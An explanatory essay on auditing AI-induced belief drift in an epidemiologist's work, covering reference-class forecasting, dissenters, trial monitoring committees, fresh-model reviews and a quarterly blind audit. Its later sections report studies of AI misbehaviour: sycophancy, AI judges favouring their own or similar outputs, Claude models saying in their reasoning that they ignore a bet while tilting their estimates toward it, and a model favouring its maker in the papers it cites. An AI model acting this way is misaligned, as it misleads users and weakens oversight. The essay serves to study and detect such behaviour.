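Some of the beliefs that matter most, such as a view about how much evidence a public warning needs, will never be scored. Logging claims that resolve sooner in place of the additive hypothesis only partly solves this, because a person can forecast trials well and still be wrong about what the results show together. Regrading old studies is a better check on her standards of evidence, as it was for the laboratory's summaries. The tests of movement work on unresolved claims but need many of them, so they cannot show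 whether her view of this one hypothesis has drifted.

People also choose what to log. METR's developers held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI, and one of them finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without it. The epidemiologist could similarly leave out the questions on which she relies most on her assistant, because she would hate to lose its help. Her log would then cover mainly the claims that the assistant had influenced least. A colleague could choose some of the claims, or take them from an existing list, such as the trials due to report that year. The log should also keep the claims she abandons, with a note of when and why.

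The most direct threat to the log is letting the assistant help write it. If she asks it for 40 forecastable claims about the additive, its selection may reflect its own view of the topic. If it suggests a probability or completes her reasons, the baseline already contains its influence, and later comparisons will understate the total change. A sycophantic assistant that can read the log can also fit its answers to her ratings. She should write each claim, probability and reason before she opens the assistant, store the log where the assistant can't read it, and ask a colleague who hasn't seen her ratings to judge whether each claim came true.

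## Outside-view audits, from curriculum planning to fresh AI reviewers

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked each member to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it.

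In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman points out that Fox's estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox knew what had happened to the other teams but did not connect it with his forecast until somebody asked. Taking an outside view therefore doesn't always require an outsider. The epidemiologist could ask herself how often claims like hers have held up, a separate question from how strong her studies look.

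The team heard Fox's answer, debated it for a few minutes and carried on. Kahneman thinks they should have quit that day. The project took another eight years, within Fox's range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls that a fluke. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from many projects rather than this story.

### Reference-class forecasting

The formal version of Kahneman's question is reference-class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides it into three steps:

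1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Find out how those projects turned out, and arrange the results as a distribution.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

A forecaster can still use the original estimate if such estimates have had some value in the past. The corrected estimate starts at the class average and moves part of the way back:

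corrected estimate = class average + r × (original estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes in similar cases. Suppose the teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, Kahneman's team guessed 2, and r is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years, with a 40% chance of never finishing.

Flyvbjerg's evidence that planners need this correction comes from transport projects. Final costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes in both directions would have averaged out near zero. He blames both optimism and deliberate understatement by people who wanted their projects approved. Looking up past results avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the planners' account of their own project.

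In 2004 the British government began using the method for large transport projects, with corrections that Flyvbjerg helped calculate. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), railway planners who accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to their cost estimate. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives the example of an unusual civil engineering project estimated at £100 million. The generic upper correction for such projects is 66%, which raises the estimate to £166 million. The Treasury prefers organisations to use their own past results if they have them.

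These corrections serve the same purpose as D, the expected overshoot in Briggs's version of Reflection, but planners calculate them from past cases. The epidemiologist could likewise estimate D from her prediction log. If only 65% of the claims she rated at 80% came true, D for such ratings is about 15 points.

The Treasury also lets planners reduce a correction. In its example, they spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have added £30 million. The correction falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total becomes £146 million. A reviewer of the epidemiologist's belief could likewise start with a discount and reduce it after ruling out a particular problem, for example by confirming that her assistant's literature search had also found the negative studies.

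The method seems to make budgets more realistic. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that Britain, which used it, beat its target probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States, which did not, fell 17% short. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and a larger budget is easier to keep to. The result also concerns how good the estimates were, not how well the projects were built. Britain used the method to set the risk reserve for its high-speed railway, HS2, and costs still rose far beyond the original budget. *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, from the Institution of Civil Engineers, attributes the overrun to other causes, including a delivery team that lacked the commercial skills it needed.

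### Choosing the class

A harder problem is deciding which past cases count as similar. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says this choice involves "both art and science" and that finding valid data takes the most time. Road builders have many past cases to use. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), a study for Hong Kong's government, compared 25 local projects with 863 similar ones. Scientific hypotheses are rarely this easy to group.

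The epidemiologist could easily find two classes that support opposite conclusions. In 2011, the statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr reviewed 52 claims from observational studies, many of them about vitamins, that randomised trials had later tested. The trials confirmed none of the claims, and five found a significant effect in the opposite direction. But in 2021, Lukas Schwingshackl and colleagues compared trials with cohort studies on 97 questions about diet and disease, and found that the estimated effects differed by only about 9% on average. The results conflict partly because the first study counted significant findings and the second compared effect sizes.

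Suppose her own evidence is four times as likely if the additive causes bowel disease as if it doesn't. If one in five similar claims holds up, she starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends at 50%. If half of them do, she starts at even odds and ends at 80%. The choice of reference class could therefore explain the whole difference between her January and July ratings.

This lets people choose the class that produces the answer they want and then present the result as objective. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that a problem usually has several outside views, with no clear rule for picking one. Daniel Kokotajlo once promoted the outside view enthusiastically, but he came to think that people were abusing the term and applying it to too many different things. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, he recommended replacing it with more precise words.

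The objection is a good reason for care, but it doesn't show that intuition would do better. An auditor can limit the abuse by naming two or three classes before looking up how often claims in each held up, and by reporting the result for each. The person whose belief is under review should not choose the classes. If the classes give 50% and 80%, the auditor has learned that the question is still open, which the epidemiologist may not have realised.

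### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Most audits also need a reviewer who looks at the particular case. Reviewers differ in how much they share with the person they are checking.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer shares with the epidemiologist | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Her assistant, in the same conversation | Everything the two have written so far | Almost any error it has already endorsed |
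| The same model in a new account | The model's training | The model's own leanings |
| Another company's model | Much of the same training text | Errors common to many models |
| A colleague in her laboratory | Local standards, and perhaps the assistant | Standards that have slipped for everyone |
| A specialist elsewhere who doesn't use the assistant | The training and fashions of the field | Mistakes common in the field |

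People further from a question are more independent, but they often know less about it. If an outsider misunderstands the studies, their disagreement with her won't be useful. The ideal reviewer knows the subject but did not take part in the conversations.

An organisation that has no such person may ask someone to argue the other side. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a real dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions. This held for three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's actual opinion. In related work that year, Nemeth and others found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

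An assigned critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than expert advice that nobody challenged. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that real disagreement was more effective than an assigned critic at stopping groups of employees and managers from looking mainly for information that supported their views. The best critic seems to be someone who already disagrees, if the organisation can find one.

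When the epidemiologist asks her assistant for the strongest case against her hypothesis, it is an assigned critic and would argue for the hypothesis just as readily if asked. Weak objections from a critic that doesn't believe them are poor evidence that no strong ones exist, but they may still make her more confident.

### Committees that see what the investigators cannot

Large clinical trials have a more demanding kind of reviewer, a data monitoring committee, which looks at the accumulating results for each treatment while the doctors running the trial remain unaware of them. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is clearly harmful or clearly better.

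The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this arrangement matters. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The trial compared several of these drugs with a placebo. It stopped two of them in 1989, after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the placebo. An individual doctor saw only a few of these patients and would have expected some deaths after a heart attack, so nobody could have seen the pattern without comparing the groups.

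The committees also work with statistical limits that the trial's designers fix in advance. Repeated looks at growing data make a false alarm more likely. If a committee applies the usual 5% standard at each of five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors at the first of five looks and about 2.0 at the last. The committee may use its judgement in weighing other evidence, but it cannot choose the limit after seeing the result.

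Even with fixed limits, an audit that stops at its first alarm will probably overstate drift. Dirk Bassler and colleagues reported in 2010 that trials stopped early for benefit showed considerably larger effects than completed trials of the same questions. A lucky run of results helps a trial cross its limit, and a chance run of results can help set off an audit's alarm in the same way.

Changes in belief are harder to measure than deaths, so most audits will be less decisive than a clinical trial's monitoring committee. An organisation can still separate roles as the committee does. Someone outside the group can keep the results comparing work done with and without AI, and the group can agree on a limit for the difference before anyone knows the result.

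### Asking a fresh model

An AI reviewer is cheaper than a committee and can answer within minutes. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a guide by the researcher eggsyntax for people in roughly Allan Brooks's position, sets out a procedure for using one. The user takes the idea to a leading model they have never discussed it with, using a new account or at least turning off all memory and personalisation. Before reading the answer, they decide how much weight to give it.

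The user then attaches a document with the main claims and evidence and asks for a critical analysis. The guide's prompt leaves out whose work it is, because models often validate work that users present as their own. Using this prompt, the user asks whether the project is scientifically valid and new, and whether the mathematics is right. The user also notes that some people do interesting research with AI while others have fooled themselves, and asks which applies here. The model has to consider several explanations, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the author. Requesting an email lets the user receive criticism without admitting to being the author.

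The guide warns against showing a critical answer to the original assistant, which may explain it away, and against a long discussion with the new model, which could begin to agree once the user's preferred answer becomes clear. A neutral question to Gemini helped Brooks recover, but his earlier leading question to it had not.

Under the guide, people who pass the check should then write down a specific prediction and test it with an experiment. One reader objected that plenty of good science doesn't follow that pattern. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that exceptions would give people who had fooled themselves an easy excuse to skip the test.

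In the comments below the guide, eggsyntax described some informal trials. The first used a real case from someone who believed in a breakthrough. At a reader's suggestion, eggsyntax also tried the prompt on three posts that the website LessWrong had rejected, using two models for each. Both models rated the first and third posts poorly, and one found a critical flaw in the first post's mathematics. They differed on the second post, a plan for achieving human-level AI. One model described it as a careful engineering proposal, while the other described its main conclusion as lacking justification. The post was full of jargon, and eggsyntax also found it hard to judge.

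These results are encouraging, but the trials apparently included no work known to be good, so a model that criticised everything would have done about as well. A laboratory could test the prompt properly by mixing sound studies with flawed ones and counting how often the model told them apart.

Deciding the weight beforehand is the most useful part of the procedure because it stops the epidemiologist from accepting praise and dismissing criticism. It also has a mathematical consequence. Suppose she is at 80%, thinks there is a 90% chance that the fresh model will support her hypothesis, and says that support would take her to 84%. Under Reflection, her expected rating after the check has to equal her rating now, so if x is her rating after an unfavourable answer,

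0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × x = 80%

which gives x = 44%. If she isn't willing to fall that far, she should not rise to 84% when the answer is favourable. If no answer could lower her rating, the check is not a test.

She would also have to change what she submits, because the guide is for people with a finished theory and her opinion has changed gradually. She could give the fresh model the studies in random order, without her rating or her assistant's summaries, and ask how likely the hypothesis is. For a few questions, the model should search for the studies itself, because a one-sided collection would mislead any reviewer.

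### Errors that models share

A fresh account removes the influence of the conversation but leaves the model's training unchanged. Switching to another company's model only partly solves this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, models that chose wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

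Suppose two models each judge claims correctly 80% of the time, and a claim starts at 50%. One endorsement raises it to 80%. If the models' errors are independent, a second endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and raises the claim to 94%. But suppose that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time. For the second model still to be right 80% of the time overall, it must be right in 90% of the cases where the first one is right. The second endorsement then multiplies the odds by only

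0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

which takes the claim from 80% to 86%. A third model with the same blind spots would add even less.

Shared errors can also affect how models grade work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave better scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. In Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), *Value Leakage*, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to different models. Both companies' agents more often chose answers attributed to a more capable model, so an organisation would have been wrong to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

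Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If the epidemiologist asks a model to choose between her assistant's summary and a colleague's, its choice may be weak evidence of which is more accurate.

Removing information worked better than asking the agents to be fair. When Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, Anthropic's agent stopped favouring the labels but OpenAI's did not. Neither agent showed the bias when told to load only the questions and answers. A laboratory should therefore delete names and sources from a file before a person or model reviews it.

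### Testing the assistant itself

An audit can also look for the cause of drift in the assistant. The conversation so far, an update to the model, or a leaning that was there from the start could have shaped its answers.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the first by asking models the same questions before and after they had taken in a lot of text. In one test, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. In others, models answered political survey questions before and after either reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures or researching the same topics online. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed.

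| Model | After debate | After reading | After online research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The debates used different questions, so the first column is not directly comparable with the others. Some of the smaller changes may also be ordinary variation, because models can give different answers to the same question. But research changed what some models did more than what they said. After doing research, Gemini made different choices 23.6% of the time in practical tasks that implied a political position. The epidemiologist should therefore test which studies her assistant selects as well as what it says about the additive.

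When Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to a survey question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, so the text as a whole seemed to cause them. An assistant's view of the additive could therefore, in principle, change after long conversations about something else. The researchers measured the shifts immediately, so we don't know how long they last, and newer models may behave differently.

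Companies also update models without changing the models' names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to tell such a change from noise. Kaplan wrote 30 questions to test one tendency, such as whether a model seeks more resources than it needs, and put each question in six wordings. Every version of a model answered the whole set twice, and the difference between the two runs shows how much apparent change comes from chance. He then compared versions question by question, which is more precise than comparing their average scores.

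With 30 questions, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending mainly on how much the model's answers varied. More questions would have made smaller changes detectable, but a better AI grader would have helped little, because most of the noise came from the model under test.

Kaplan retrained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its score on the resource-seeking questions fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, it fell by 30.4 points. He tested only small open models and caused the drift on purpose, so a commercial update might look quite different. But the result is a good reason to run the questions with the settings people use, and with reasoning both on and off if some staff turn it off for speed.

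Leanings are hard to see in any single answer, so Betley and colleagues compared answers to prompts that differed in one detail that should not matter. They asked models for rough estimates, such as how many spots all living giraffes have, and mentioned a bet. In one version, an estimate above a certain number would send money to a good cause. In the other, an estimate below it would. An unaffected model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. The most biased models' estimates did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6's did so about 58% of the time. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet while adjusting the estimate until it favored the good cause.

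A test closer to the epidemiologist's work concerned career advice. The user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for relevant research papers. One paper, about how people can make their own jobs more interesting, favours accepting the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from its maker, Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Each list of papers could look reasonable by itself. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

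She can combine these methods in one set of questions from her own field.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| A fresh account answers the set twice in January | The size of ordinary variation |
| A fresh account answers in January and again in July | The company has changed the model |
| A fresh account and her own account both answer in July | Her earlier conversations affect the answers |
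| One version says that she believes the hypothesis, and another that she doubts it | Sycophancy |
| One version names an industry funder, and another a charity | A leaning about who paid for the study |

Answers can differ for good reasons. In July the model's answers may reflect a trial published in May, and a study's funder can affect how much she should trust the study. Some of the questions should therefore have known answers, so that she can check whether the assistant has become more accurate.

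An assistant that never changed its answers would pass most of these tests but be useless. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) suggests a measure that accounts for this by taking how often a model updates when there is new evidence and subtracting how often it updates when there is none. The paper uses it to test how well older models tracked users' changing opinions in scripted conversations, but she could adapt it. If her assistant changes 70% of its answers after she shows it a strong trial and 50% after she only sounds enthusiastic, it scores 0.2, while a good assistant should score close to 1.

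### A quarterly audit for a group of 12

Suppose the epidemiologist works in a group of 12 people who assess studies with the same assistant. Each quarter, every member assesses six studies and rates the chance that a larger study would confirm the main finding. A coin toss decides which three they may discuss with the assistant. This gives the group 36 assessments done with AI and 36 done without it for comparison.

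A coordinator from outside the group removes names, ratings, dates and all AI text from the files. Reviewers from another group, who have not used the assistant on these studies, then rate the files without knowing which set each belongs to. Including some old files would show whether the reviewers' standards are changing, as with the laboratory's regraded summaries.

For each file, the coordinator measures how much further the member's rating lies towards the side the member favoured. Suppose this gap averages 12 points with AI and 4 without it. The assistant's estimated effect is the difference, 8 points. Some gap is normal even without AI, because when chance pushes a rating up, the member also appears to favour the higher side.

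One quarter is too short to be sure of that. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is

20 × √(2/36) ≈ 4.7 points

so the audit can reliably detect an effect of about 13 points. After four quarters the standard error falls to 2.4 and the detectable effect to about 7 points. The real figures would be somewhat worse, because one person's six ratings are not fully independent.

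The group can borrow its limits from clinical trials. In the first three quarters it acts only if the accumulated difference exceeds three standard errors, and at the end of the year it acts if the difference exceeds two. The limit falls from 14 points in the first quarter to just under 5 at the end of the year, so a steady 8-point difference would cross it only at the end of the year. The coordinator hides the running total from the members until then so that they cannot adjust their ratings to it.

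The group can act on individual files immediately. If a member and a reviewer differ by more than 30 points, a third person reads the file, and the group postpones any irreversible decision that depends on it. Ordinary disagreement would produce about ten such files a quarter. For six of the files done with AI, a reviewer also searches for evidence from scratch, because reviewers who read only what the assistant found cannot tell what it left out.

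| Task | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|
| Preparing 72 files, at 10 minutes each | 12 |
| Blind reviews, at 30 minutes each | 36 |
| Third readings of about ten files | 5 |
| Six independent searches, at two hours each | 12 |
| Extra time for 36 assessments without AI, at 20 minutes each | 12 |
| Running the fixed questions on the assistant | 4 |
| Analysis | 6 |
| A one-hour meeting for 12 people | 12 |
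| Total | 99 |

That is about eight hours per member, or just under 2% of the group's working time. Two groups could share the work by reviewing each other's files. If both use the same assistant, the reviewers should at least rate each file before they open it, and the coordinator should send a few files to an outside specialist who doesn't use that assistant.

A large effect still wouldn't establish that members had drifted. Their ratings might be higher because the assistant had explained a difficult method that the reviewers misunderstood. The group can find out by scoring both sets of ratings against larger studies as they appear. Until then, the third readers can record whose reasons were better. If the members usually turn out to be right, the group should keep using the assistant as before and give the reviewers the same explanation.
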